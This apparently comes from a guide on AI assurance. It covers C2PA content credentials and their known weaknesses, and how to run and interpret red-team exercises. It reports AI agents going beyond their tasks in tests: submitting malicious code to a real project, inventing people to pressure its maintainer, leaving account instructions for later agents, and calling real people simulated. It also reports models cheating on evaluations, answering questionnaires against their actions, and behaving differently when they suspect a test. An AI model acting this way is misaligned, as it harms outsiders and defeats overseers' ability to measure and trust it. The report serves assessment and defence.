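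These steps follow version 2.3 of the specification, from January 2026. The July guidance on version 2.4 describes the same sequence in less detail.

Pellworth can record much more in the assertions than the fact that AI made a picture. C2PA's *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026) describes a new AI-disclosure assertion for the model's provenance and the degree of human oversight. Other assertions can mark which part of a picture a model altered, or record the prompt, reference images and random seed. The model's details would be especially useful to an auditor because they could link a picture to the version of the system that a laboratory tested.

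Next, the customer crops the picture in an editor that supports C2PA. According to C2PA's implementation guidance, the editor keeps Pellworth's manifest and adds a new one to the file's store, recording in it any earlier assertions the editor has removed. The new manifest contains the hash that should match the cropped file. Pellworth's original hash no longer matches the file because the pixels have changed.

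The news desk therefore relies on the editing software for part of the history. According to C2PA's *FAQs*, the new manifest can show that the software checked the earlier picture's manifest when it opened the picture. Checking the full earlier history requires the earlier picture's data. If the customer had used software without C2PA support, the file would have lost its manifest or kept one that no longer matched.

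Finally, a journalist uploads the file to a validator. In the 2024 edition of C2PA's specification, *Content Credentials*, the validator first finds the newest manifest and its claim. It then checks, in order, the signature, the time stamp, whether the signing certificate has been revoked, the assertions, the earlier manifests and the file itself. The 2026 guidance lists three results users may see. "Valid" means that the manifest and content are intact, though the signer may be unknown. "Trusted" means that the signer is also on C2PA's trust list. The third result is that the validator found no Content Credentials.

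The difference between "valid" and "trusted" matters because anyone can make their own key and certificate and sign whatever they like.

| What someone does to the file | What a validator finds |
|---|---|
| Repaints part of the picture | The file no longer matches its hash |
| Rewrites an assertion | The assertion no longer matches its hash in the claim |
| Rewrites the claim as well | The signature fails |
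| Removes the whole manifest | No Content Credentials |
| Replaces the manifest and signs with a home-made certificate | An intact manifest from an unknown signer |
| Changes bytes that the hash skips | Nothing wrong |

The last row needs explaining. A manifest sits inside the file, so the hash has to skip at least the manifest's own bytes. The specification also lets the claim generator skip other data, such as a photograph's location, so that a photographer can delete it later without breaking the signature. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues changed the GPS location of a signed picture from Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone. The validator they used, which C2PA lists as conforming, displayed the false location without a warning.

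They found a similar weakness in the time stamp. It covers the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers to the time stamp, so someone can remove it and attach another. Validators displayed the new date without noting that it might not be the original. An honest time-stamping authority certifies only the current time, so a replacement would ordinarily make a picture look newer than it is. That could still do harm, for example if someone passed off a photo of an old flood as this week's.

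### What a valid signature leaves open

The best result the journalist can get is "trusted". It means that the holder of a particular key signed the manifest, that a listed authority issued the certificate for that key, and that the protected parts of the file have not changed since signing, but it doesn't establish whether the high street flooded.

A valid signature doesn't prove that a manifest's assertions are accurate. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) gives the example of a manifest that attributes a picture to a human author. The signature can be valid even if a model generated the whole picture, although a watermark in the picture might then contradict the manifest. C2PA's guiding principles limit validation to whether assertions are "associated with the underlying asset, correctly formed, and free from tampering".

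According to Creator Assertions' *Identity Assertion* (2024), the signer is usually the vendor of the hardware or software, not the person who made the picture. A signed photograph therefore carries a claim generated by a camera company's product about what the camera did, and that claim may not mention the photographer.

A manifest can mislead without containing a false statement. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out that cryptographic checks cannot reveal events that nobody recorded. A person could also point a C2PA camera at a screen showing an AI-generated flood. The camera would correctly record that it had taken a photograph, and most viewers would wrongly conclude that the flood was real. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* includes a depth measurement to check that the subject was three-dimensional. As of December 2026, it works only for still pictures.

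The credibility of the assertions depends partly on where they are signed. According to *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), high-confidence results are possible when a provider creates the content, signs it and validates it in a secure environment with trustworthy administrators. Signing on phones, cameras and laptops is less reliable because their owners can tamper with the devices. The paper predicts that signing on such devices will produce misleading manifests, including some that mark real content as synthetic, which someone could use to discredit a genuine photograph. Pellworth signs on its own servers, so its assertion that its model made a picture is among the more credible ones a manifest can contain.

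### When the manifest is missing

Screenshots, re-encoding and most upload paths strip the manifest from a file, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. C2PA's security considerations include no protection against someone removing the whole manifest. A picture without one might therefore come from an ordinary camera, a generator that doesn't sign its output, or a screenshot of a Pellworth picture.

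Suppose 1,000 pictures reach the news desk. Pellworth's chatbot made 100 of them, and 90 of those lost their manifests on the way. None of the other 900 had one. Before the journalist checks for a manifest, the chance that a given picture came from Pellworth is 10%. If she finds none, the chance falls only slightly, to 90 in 990, or 9.1%.

An auditor who collects pictures directly from Pellworth's servers, by contrast, can use a missing manifest as evidence. She knows that the pictures came from Pellworth's generator and that no platform or screenshot has removed their manifests, so each missing manifest is a failure of Pellworth's marking.

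C2PA also has a way to recover lost manifests. The provider keeps a copy in an online repository and links it to the picture through a soft binding, which is either a watermark or a fingerprint. A fingerprint is a number computed from the picture's visible content, so it requires no change to the picture. C2PA calls a manifest that can be recovered this way a Durable Content Credential. A soft binding is less certain than the hash, because fingerprint matching is probabilistic and people can remove or forge watermarks. *Authenticated Contradictions* also mentions attacks in which someone crafts a picture to match another picture's soft binding, so that the crafted picture inherits the other's history.

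### The Conformance Program

A signing certificate is a small data file that connects a key to a name. It differs greatly from the certificates that auditors issue under ISO/IEC 42001, but in C2PA's system a product must pass an assessment before it can get a signing certificate that validators will trust. C2PA launched this assessment, the Conformance Program, on 4 June 2025.

The program has the parts of a certification scheme in ISO's sense and is closest to product certification. It covers products that create manifests (generator products), products that check them (validator products), and the certificate authorities that issue signing certificates.

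An applicant starts with an expression of interest. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*, the applicant then signs a legal agreement with C2PA, provides evidence such as diagrams and documentation, and works with the program's staff to settle any questions. For a generator product, the applicant must also describe the security architecture. Pellworth would have to explain which other systems its product relies on, how it creates and stores its signing keys, and how it protects the product against misconfiguration, abuse and attack.

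If the application succeeds, C2PA adds the product to a public list, and its maker can apply to an authority for a signing certificate. The authority sets the fee. It may also ask for live evidence from the product, such as proof that a secure chip holds the key.

Generator products have one of two assurance levels. Level 2, the higher, gives more confidence that what a product signs reflects how its maker intended it to behave. C2PA sets a maximum level for each product based on its security design, and the authority writes a level into each signing certificate. A copy of the product can have a lower level than this maximum, perhaps because it runs on a device with weaker key storage. Neither level guarantees that the assertions are true, but a newspaper could reasonably give more weight to a level 2 signature.

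By 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed C2PA's conformance programme. These are small numbers for an organisation with more than 500 members, although companies may use the specification without passing. More than 120 other companies had expressed interest, and C2PA warned buyers about a queue. C2PA advises buyers of products that haven't passed to ask for a demonstration, including a check of whether other tools recognise the manifests as valid. Its guidance doesn't give the number of certificate authorities, but C2PA lists them in a searchable public register, the Conformance Explorer.

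How much a listing proves depends on what C2PA checks. Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025) summarises a talk that the program's representative gave shortly before the launch. The representative explained that applicants in the first phase would themselves assert that they met the requirements, because audits would have been too complex for a quick start. Golaszewski and colleagues studied an early version of the program and concluded that it certified products without technical review. Their April 2026 summary still describes the evidence as largely self-reported, and adds that C2PA sets no security requirements for validators and examines neither products' source code nor how they function.

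C2PA describes the program more favourably. In its July guidance, it says that products must demonstrate correctness before it lists them, and it presents a listing as an "independent signal". The program may have become stricter since the critics examined it, but C2PA doesn't explain in the guidance who tests a product or how.

An outside body makes the decision, so it carries more weight than a declaration by Pellworth alone. But critics say the decision rests mainly on what the applicant writes about itself. A reviewer of documents might notice a plan to keep signing keys in an unprotected file, but would probably miss an error in the code. C2PA's impartiality is also open to question because it assesses its own members' products. Google, for example, participates in C2PA, and its Pixel 10 Pro is a conforming product.

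The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* compares the program with those that check whether Bluetooth and Wi-Fi devices work together. By that standard, the most worrying finding is that validators give inconsistent results. When Golaszewski and colleagues gave the same image to several widely used validators, some reported it as valid and others as invalid. Users could also get conflicting answers about whether AI had made the image.

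### Joining and leaving the trust lists

A certificate authority joins C2PA's trust list by meeting the program's certificate policy. Authorities on the list may issue full signing certificates only to conforming products, according to *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program*. A validator follows the chain from the product's certificate up to an authority on the list and treats the signer as unknown if it can't find one. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists* describes a second list, for the authorities behind time stamps.

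Before the program existed, validators used an interim trust list, which C2PA froze on 1 January 2026. Nobody can now add certificates to it or update it. Certificates already on it can still sign until they expire, and pictures signed while those certificates were in force still count as valid under the older rules. Validators may consult both the old and new lists but must show users which one a signature relies on. C2PA's own Verify website was still using the interim list after the freeze.

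Certificates expire, and an authority can revoke one early if a key leaks or a product turns out to be faulty. If C2PA removed an authority from its trust list, every product with a certificate from that authority would immediately lose its trusted status, whether or not it was faulty.

An old picture should not become invalid because the signer's certificate has expired. A time stamp lets a validator confirm that the picture was signed while the certificate was in force, and C2PA expects manifests with time stamps to remain valid indefinitely. But time stamps are optional. Golaszewski and colleagues describe an image from a pilot project of Arizona's Secretary of State that validated in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. They attribute such failures partly to expired certificates. US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months, so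 a signature that fails within a year is of little use for those records.

### The Nikon Z6 III

In the best-known failure so far, Adam Horshack demonstrated that a Nikon Z6 III could sign an AI-generated image. The camera itself produced the signature, so he didn't have to break the cryptography. A validator that checked only the signature and the hash would have found both valid, even though the image's apparent origin was false.

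Golaszewski and colleagues report that Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Revocation works only if validators check for it. When the researchers later tested the image with two conforming validators, Adobe's Inspect reported the signature as valid and Verifieddit reported it as invalid. Neither showed that Nikon had revoked the certificate. A journalist using Inspect could have accepted the forgery months after the revocation.

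Adobe's tool may not have broken any rule, because C2PA makes revocation checks optional for validators, mainly to protect privacy. A validator that does check must ask the certificate authority about the individual certificate, which can reveal what someone is looking at. C2PA forbids the alternative, in which the validator downloads the authority's whole list of revoked certificates and searches it locally. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that this is better for privacy because the authority never learns which certificate was checked.

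Even universal checks would not solve the problem of older pictures. C2PA lets an authority revoke only the signatures made after a certain time. This works when a key is stolen, because pictures signed before the theft are still reliable. But with a design flaw, forgeries may date from any time since the feature became available. To exclude them all, a camera maker has to withdraw trust from honest photographers' pictures from the same period too.

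### ISO 22144 and its neighbours

C2PA's specification is an industry document, but regulators and buyers often prefer to cite an international standard. ISO's project 22144 aims to turn the specification into one. ISO's *Authenticity of Information* shows that by January 2025 the project had reached the enquiry phase, in which ISO's members comment and vote on a draft. The project was on a fast track, so a positive vote would have led directly to publication.

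The Association for Information Science and Technology's *ISO/DIS 22144, Authenticity of Information* records its "No" to the draft standard in the consultation. The association thought the technical details were fine but wanted better references. The draft cited an outdated description of Dublin Core, a common vocabulary for metadata, and was inconsistent about which editions of other standards it referred to. None of these editorial complaints concerns the security of the signatures.

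The project seems to have gone backwards since then. In January 2025, *Authenticity of Information*, a page from the German standards institute DIN, listed it as a draft international standard. By July 2026, DIN listed it as a committee draft, which is an earlier stage. DIN doesn't give a reason, and the objections from ASIS&T alone would hardly explain the change. For now, a contract or certification scheme that requires Content Credentials would do better to name a version of C2PA's own specification.

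Other projects overlap with this one. *Authenticity of information*, from the Serbian standards institute (ISS), lists ISO 32008, which would extend ISO 22144 for PDF files. Consultation on the committee draft of ISO 32008 closed in August 2025. ISO published the core part of the JPEG committee's JPEG Trust standard (ISO/IEC 21617) in 2025, and the committee has planned a separate part on watermarking. According to DIN, the MPEG committee, known for video formats, began work on ISO/IEC 26080, "Authenticity for Media", in February 2026. Its first part covers vocabulary, so assessors won't be able to test anything against the standard for some time.

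### Privacy

A detailed record of where a picture came from can also contain information about the person who made it. In *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a review for the World Privacy Forum, Kaye and Dixon (2025) discuss C2PA metadata as a new source of data for others to store and use. They also examine its connections with outside repositories, digital wallets and identity systems, and C2PA's decision to move identity out of its core specification.

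*How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) retells a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS. A documentary filmmaker wants to pass footage of corporate wrongdoing to reporters anonymously. Her editing software supports C2PA, and she uses it because her distributors require it. When she installed the software, she entered her name, email address and country. The footage could now identify her, even though she has never used AI.

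C2PA says that, to protect privacy, its core specification does not support attributing content to people or organisations. Since version 2.0, the actors in a manifest have been hardware and software. Anyone who wants to add a name can use an optional extension, the identity assertion. C2PA also strongly encourages developers to let users control what goes into a manifest.

This answer deals with names in the core specification but leaves other ways to identify someone open. C2PA's own example of a photograph's manifest includes camera details and the GPS location. Together with the time, those could let an employer or a police force work out who was there. Encouragement is also weaker than a requirement, and the filmmaker in the scenario can't simply choose other software.

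Some of C2PA's privacy protections have weakened its security. It lets cameras leave the location out of the hash so that photographers can delete it, but this also lets forgers change it. It made revocation checks optional, partly so that certificate authorities would not learn what people view, but without those checks, forgeries like the one from the Nikon camera can go undetected. Golaszewski and colleagues think C2PA could protect both privacy and security by using extra signatures to cover deletions and downloadable lists of revoked certificates. Version 2.3 and the Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of their suggestions, but the researchers report that version 2.4 addressed none of their remaining concerns.

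## What can a red-team exercise prove, and can it be standardised?

A watermark or signature can't show a customer whether Pellworth's chatbot would help a fraudster, so Pellworth relies on red-teaming for that. Its narrower misuse claim is that twenty testers, with two days each, failed to get a working phishing kit out of version 3.1. How much weight a customer should give this result depends on how Pellworth ran the exercise and on some fairly simple arithmetic.

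### The stages of an exercise

Pellworth first sets the scope by naming the version of the model and everything around it that could affect the outcome, such as the standing instructions, the filters and any tools the chatbot can use. It also lists the harms it wants to test for and anything the testers must leave alone, such as other companies' systems. Then it writes a threat model, which describes the assumed attacker's goals, knowledge and resources. Pellworth's attacker is a small-time fraudster with an ordinary account and one weekend to try. If the testers play this fraudster and find nothing, Pellworth has learned very little about what a criminal group with programmers and a budget could do.

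The next decision is how much access the testers get. They can use the public app like any customer, or Pellworth can switch off its filters and let them test the model directly. Testers usually find more problems with the filters off, but customers use the model with the filters on, so careful testers report the two sets of results separately. Outside testers often have to take whatever access the provider offers.

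During testing, people try to get the forbidden result by hand, with programs that try large numbers of variations, or both. The most useful practice at this stage is to log every attempt, including the failed ones. Without a record of the failures, nobody can tell whether three successes came from ten attempts or ten thousand.

Graders then decide which outputs count as failures. A chatbot can appear to comply and still produce something useless, so the graders need a written definition of a "working phishing kit", preferably one set before testing begins. In large exercises, another AI model often grades the outputs first, and people check a sample.

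The report lists the findings, their severity and the test conditions. Pellworth fixes what it can, and the testers return. They need to try paraphrases as well as the original attempt, since a new filter might block one wording but not another. They also need to try ordinary requests, because a chatbot that refused every question about email would pass a retest that used only attacks, but would frustrate its users.

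The published guides emphasise different parts of this process. NIST's *Generative AI Profile* (2024) is largely about who does the testing. It distinguishes exercises by members of the public, by experts, by a mix of both, and by people working with AI, and it warns that the results depend on the team's background and expertise. OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks, organises its *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) by what the team tests: the model, how a company has built it into a product, the infrastructure it runs on, and the system's behaviour in use. The guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute describes the steps of an exercise in order, from planning through the attacks to the improvements afterwards.

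The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published principles for evaluating misuse safeguards in February 2025. That May it added an example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. This may be the most useful approach for an auditor, because the provider has to connect each test to the claim it supports. OWASP's division is useful for checking the scope of an exercise, since a team can easily spend weeks testing a model and never look at the filter in front of it. None of these guides sets a number of successful attacks at which a system fails.

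### One failure and no failures

If one of the twenty testers gets a working phishing kit out of version 3.1, Pellworth's claim is false, whether or not the testers resembled typical users or made representative requests. The testers can also repeat the attempt to measure how reliably it works. A model's output is partly random, so an attempt that worked once might work in only ten of the next fifty tries.

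A clean result is much harder to interpret. If every try has the same chance p of causing a failure, and the tries are independent, the chance of getting through n tries without a failure is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If a system fails on 1% of tries, a red team that makes 100 tries has about a 37% chance of seeing no failures. With 300 tries, that chance drops to about 5%. So after 300 tries without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of tries gives a good approximation of this upper limit.

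| Random tries without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Failures at that rate in a million similar requests |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

These limits hold only for tries drawn at random from the situations that matter, but red-teamers choose theirs deliberately. Suppose Pellworth's 20 testers made 15 tries each, 300 in all. If each tester spent the two days on variations of a single idea, the exercise is closer to 20 independent tries than to 300, and the limit rises from 1% to about 14%. Skill can strengthen the evidence, because experts look where failures are likely. Three hundred clean tries by experts may well be better evidence than 3,000 by beginners, but no formula converts a tester's skill into a failure rate.

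Grading also introduces error. If graders miss a fifth of the real failures, 300 tries with none flagged put the upper limit on the failure rate at 1.25% instead of 1%. Even this calculation makes the generous assumption that the tries were random.

An attacker can also send the same request many times. If a request gets past Pellworth's safeguards 1% of the time, and Pellworth lets a user send it a hundred times, a fraudster has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A low failure rate per try is reassuring only if something limits repeated attempts, so an assessor should ask about those limits as well as the rate.

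A recent experiment shows how much two clean results can differ. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, put eight models through 100 simulated security challenges and recorded how often each one tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider unconnected to the challenge. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 never did so in 300 runs, nor did OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 500. If these were random trials, the upper limits on the true rates would be about 1% and 0.6%, and GPT-5.5 would have the slightly better record.

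But the 300 runs repeated each of the 100 scenarios three times. If repetitions of a scenario always ended the same way, there would be only 100 separate tries, and the limit would be 3%. More importantly, the two models held back for different stated reasons. The main reason in the reasoning Opus 5.5 wrote while working was that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, whereas in GPT-5.5's it was that an attack would run into practical obstacles. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that models that hold back because of practical obstacles would attack more often where attacking is easier. They also caution that written reasoning may not reflect why a model acts as it does. Even so, a buyer who saw only the two zeros would have missed this difference in stated reasons.

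### The July 2026 incident

AISI built that experiment after one of its tests went wrong. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a comparison of two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks in which a model tries to reach a protected piece of data. In ten of the 122 runs, which involved seven models, a model went beyond the task and acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, the model submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

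Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs, or 21%. This figure could easily be misreported as showing that Mythos 5 attacks strangers a fifth of the time.

The test conditions rule out that reading. AISI had given the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the most a model could do. The public can't use the models in this configuration. Nobody had told the models to keep away from outsiders. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the model to believe that no permitted solution existed, and AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive methods. The mistake can't be the whole explanation, because the model also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.

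The runs weren't independent either. One agent (a model working through a long task by itself) left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. If the 43 trials had been independent, nine failures would put the failure rate between about 11% and 35% by the usual margin of error, but that range means little when one run can influence the next.

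The incident established that a model on the market in a safer configuration could carry out a sustained deception of real people without any instruction to deceive. It is close to worthless as a measure of how often customers would encounter this. Readers can only tell what such an incident does and doesn't show if the report describes the internet access, the filters, the instructions and the mistakes, as AISI's does.

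Small differences in these descriptions can matter a lot. Anthropic examined four other incidents, in tests built by an outside partner, where the testers told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access but a misconfiguration connected it to the open internet. A form with a checkbox for internet access would record these incidents the same way as AISI's test. But a model that attacks a real company after being told the company is simulated has made a different kind of error from one that was not told this.

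Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the AISI incident with simulated tools to test how the model's information affected its behaviour. A model on a long task periodically condenses its work into a summary and continues from there. The researchers added up to 16 clarifications to Mythos 5's summary, stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the internet was real. They ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels. With all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 still continued the attack every time. When they added a section with an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

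The researchers also asked the model direct questions at the same point. After about four clarifications it answered, more often than not, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. An assessor who tested Mythos 5 with a questionnaire would therefore have received mostly correct answers from a model that then acted against them. Six of the seven models in the main comparison showed a gap of this kind, so auditors have good reason not to accept question-and-answer tests as evidence about systems that act on their own.

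### When a model suspects a test

Models often write in their reasoning that they may be in a test. Järviniemi and colleagues separate two versions of this suspicion. A model with simulation awareness thinks its surroundings are artificial, so it may do things it would avoid if the consequences were real, and the test overstates the danger. A model with evaluation awareness thinks someone is checking its conduct and may behave better than usual, which leads the test to understate the danger.

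| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Signs of awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Considered in 2% of runs that its conduct was under test |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Stated the same in 24% of runs |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Suspected a test of its conduct far more often than Mythos 5 |
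| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Suspected a test of its conduct far more often than Mythos 5 |

The fall from 60% for Mythos 5 to almost nothing for its successors could mean that Anthropic's training worked, or that the newer models are better at noticing tests. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the fall to better alignment (how reliably a model acts as its developers intend). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on which explanation is right. The question seems open on the published figures, so citing the 0% as proof of improvement goes beyond the evidence.

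For GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, the 32% may be too high for real use. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) states at the outset that the institute simulated everything and had turned the filters off, and the 89% is a further reason for doubt. It would still be wrong to dismiss the result, because the attacks were outside the model's instructions even within the simulation.

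A model's statement that it's in a simulation is also poor evidence that it is. During the July incident, Mythos 5 described a real maintainer as a "persona". In the replays it often justified this by citing a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project, although many human programmers keep such a file. Every clearly invalid justification the researchers recorded favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated and that the attack could therefore proceed. They also cite an OpenAI figure that one of its models showed simulation awareness in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic, where the work was real. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers count misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model has called the situation simulated.

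Anthropic found that one of its monitoring systems would probably have missed a similar incident because the model's reasoning made the attack look legitimate. Graders can make the same mistake if they rely on a model's account of its own actions, so they should judge the actions before considering that account.

Providers have begun to publish figures on evaluation awareness, though not always the useful ones. Anthropic's investigators examined the internals of Claude Mythos 5.2 during its audits and found that in 43% of transcripts it had treated the situation as a test and let this influence a substantive choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gives hardly any estimate of the direction or size of the effect on those choices. The objection is fair, because if suspicion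 made Mythos 5.2 more careful, the audit was too favourable, and a reader needs to know by how much.

A simple first step would be to report the failure rate separately for runs with and without signs of suspicion. This comparison wouldn't establish that suspicion caused any difference, because the scenarios that arouse suspicion may differ in other ways, such as by offering a more blatant temptation. A better experiment would keep the task the same and change only the clues that reveal it is a test.

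Hiding the test completely is difficult. In April 2026 AISI described how an agent in a sealed-off test environment worked out the institute's name and a human operator's identity, despite countermeasures. The agent also reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

### How much the method changes the result

For red-team results to count in an audit, two competent teams should reach roughly the same conclusion about the same system. Government institutes have examined this in joint tests organised by what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

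In the first exercise, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on its academic knowledge, its tendency to invent answers and its performance in several languages. The second, early in 2025, was closer to red-teaming. Institutes from several countries gave two models more than 6,000 prompts in ten languages. The prompts covered subjects such as privacy and violent crime, and included attempts to get around the safeguards. People and an AI model both graded the answers. The safeguards were less robust in some languages than in others, but the AI grader's agreement with the human graders also varied by language. Part of an apparent weakness in a language such as Telugu could therefore come from the AI grader's errors.

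The third exercise, which AISI announced in July 2025, tested agents on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The institutes concentrated on problems of method and did not set out to rank models. This was sensible because anyone testing an agent has to decide which tools the model gets, how many steps it may take and how often it may start again, and each of these choices can determine whether it succeeds.

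AISI found in 2026 that raising the limit on how much computing power an agent can use changes its measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks it can solve, and how fast the field appears to be progressing. A low limit can make a model look safer than it would be if a patient attacker used it. AISI also reported that models cheated in all its evaluations of cyber capability, so a grader who checks only whether a model reached the goal may credit it with an ability it didn't use.

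The experiment on eight models has more examples. Opus 4.8 tried to deliver malicious code in 8% of runs, against 60% for Mythos 5. But 153 of Opus 4.8's 200 runs ended early because it reached the limit on how much text it can process, and the researchers think its rate could have been higher in longer runs. In the replays of the July incident, the result depended on the wording of one question. Six models gave answers at odds with their behaviour when the researchers asked whether an attack would harm a real person, but the gap was clear in only three of them when the question was whether the maintainer was real.

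Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, which ran in 2025, looked at testing from the position of companies like Pellworth. It paired 17 organisations that were using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. Each pair chose the risks that mattered for its application, so the results can't be used to rank the applications. The organisers found that firms had to work out what was worth testing in each case, and that ready-made test data seldom fitted. Firms often needed to examine the steps inside an application as well as its final answer. AI graders were useful, but only with careful design and human checks. A financial firm's chatbot and a hospital's summarising tool can both need red-teaming yet have almost no tests in common, which makes it difficult to write one standard for both.

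### The ISO/IEC 42119 series

ISO and IEC are writing a series on AI testing, numbered 42119. *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2*, published in November 2025, gives an overview. It is a technical specification, which ISO uses when a field is still developing or full agreement on a standard is not yet close.

Part 2 applies an older series on software testing, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, to AI. The first part of that series introduces the concepts, and the second describes test processes, from an organisation's general policy down to the individual test. The third covers documentation such as plans and reports, and the fourth covers techniques for designing tests. Part 2 lists the second and third parts of the older series as normative references, so some or all of their content counts as requirements of Part 2. A company following Part 2 chooses its tests based on the risks of its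 system.

Red-teaming fits into this framework because the 29119 processes allow for unscripted testing, in which the tester decides what to try next based on what has just happened. Most red-teaming works that way. An assessor can accept that nobody scripted the attacks beforehand and still ask for a plan, a record of what the testers did, and a report.

The part on red-teaming is much less advanced. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7* entered the work programme on 15 April 2025, and standards bodies still list it at that early stage. Its scope covers terminology, identifying risks and possible routes of attack, planning and running an exercise, and reporting findings. It will apply to all types of AI system and follow the 29119 processes "as appropriate".

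The scope mentions guidance and recommendations but no requirements. If the finished text keeps to that, Pellworth will be able to claim it followed Part 7, and an auditor will have difficulty showing otherwise. To use Part 7 as an audit criterion, a certification scheme would have to turn the advice into its own requirements.

According to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*, a working group has prepared a draft of Part 8. It is meant to contain requirements as well as guidance, and covers both red-teaming and benchmarking of systems that take text prompts and answer in text. In benchmarking, testers score a system against a target set beforehand. SmartCitiesWorld reports that Singapore proposed Part 8, building on its own testing frameworks, and that the responsible committee discussed it at a plenary meeting there in April 2026.

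The original proposal, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*, limits red-teaming to attacks made through prompts and excludes attacks on a model's training data. It covers only text, so Pellworth's image generator falls outside its scope. It also rules out including specific quantitative details in the standard, such as a minimum number of prompts.

With no minimum number of prompts, one company could conform after testing 50 and another after testing 5,000. If neither found a failure, treating the prompts as random trials would put the upper limits on their failure rates at about 6% and 0.06%, yet both would make the same statement of conformity. A minimum, however, would be easy to meet with thousands of near-copies of one prompt. Leaving the number open is defensible as long as the standard requires every tester to report it and to describe how the prompts differed.

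### Whether the practice is too loose to standardise

Critics doubt that red-teaming can provide assurance while people use the term so loosely. Feffer and colleagues, in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?* (2024), compared published exercises and found that they differed in purpose, what they tested, who did the testing and with what resources, and what happened to the findings. They accept that the practice can be valuable, but argue that presenting it as an answer to every risk comes close to security theatre. ISO/IEC concedes much of the point in the proposal for Part 8, which describes methods for quality assessment as "fragmented today, with little consistency in how to conduct them".

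The criticism is right about the phrase "we red-teamed our model", which could mean an afternoon's work by two employees. It's less persuasive against a documented exercise. AISI's account of the July incident is detailed enough for a reader to see which conclusions it supports, even though no standard governed the test.

One remedy would be to test every system against the same standard list of attacks, roughly as a benchmark does. This makes results easy to compare, but once the list is known, a provider can block everything on it without making the system safer against other attacks. A list also goes out of date. In February 2026 AISI described an automated technique that defeats the safeguards of the best-defended systems. A chatbot that passed a fixed set of attacks in January could have been vulnerable a month later, even if it hadn't changed.

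It seems better to standardise the process and the report, and leave the attacks to the testers.

| Stage | What a standard could fix | What the testers would choose |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | A written account of the attacker's aims, skill, time and budget | The methods such an attacker would use |
| Access | A record of the version, settings, filters and tools | How to make use of the access |
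| Testing | A log of every attempt, and a rule for when to stop | The attacks themselves |
| Grading | Written criteria, a second grader, and the graders' error rates | How to describe failures that nobody foresaw |
| Reporting | Conditions, number of attempts, severity, and signs that the model suspected a test | Which details are too dangerous to publish |
| Retesting | The changes that call for a new exercise | New variations on earlier attacks |

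Even with a fixed process, results from different teams remain hard to compare, so a buyer who wants to rank five chatbots is better off with a benchmark, preferably one whose questions the providers haven't seen. A fixed process also doesn't guarantee effort, since a weak team can fill in every form. The report would at least show the team's experience and hours, and an assessor could draw conclusions from those.

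Under such a standard, Pellworth's claim might become: "In October 2026, twenty testers with experience of fraud cases made 300 attempts on version 3.1 through the public app, with its filters on. None produced a phishing kit that either of two graders considered usable. In four attempts, the model wrote that it might be in a test." An assessor could check all of this against the log. A bank that worries more about organised crime than about amateur fraudsters would still need a different exercise.

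## Which AI certificates use this evidence, and how?

An auditor from a certification body is the outsider most likely to ask for Pellworth's red-team report. If Pellworth wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the auditor will use the report to judge how the company handles its testers' findings. A few newer schemes cover the testing of the AI system itself in more depth, and one also covers machine-readable marks on outputs.

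### How ISO/IEC 42001 certification works

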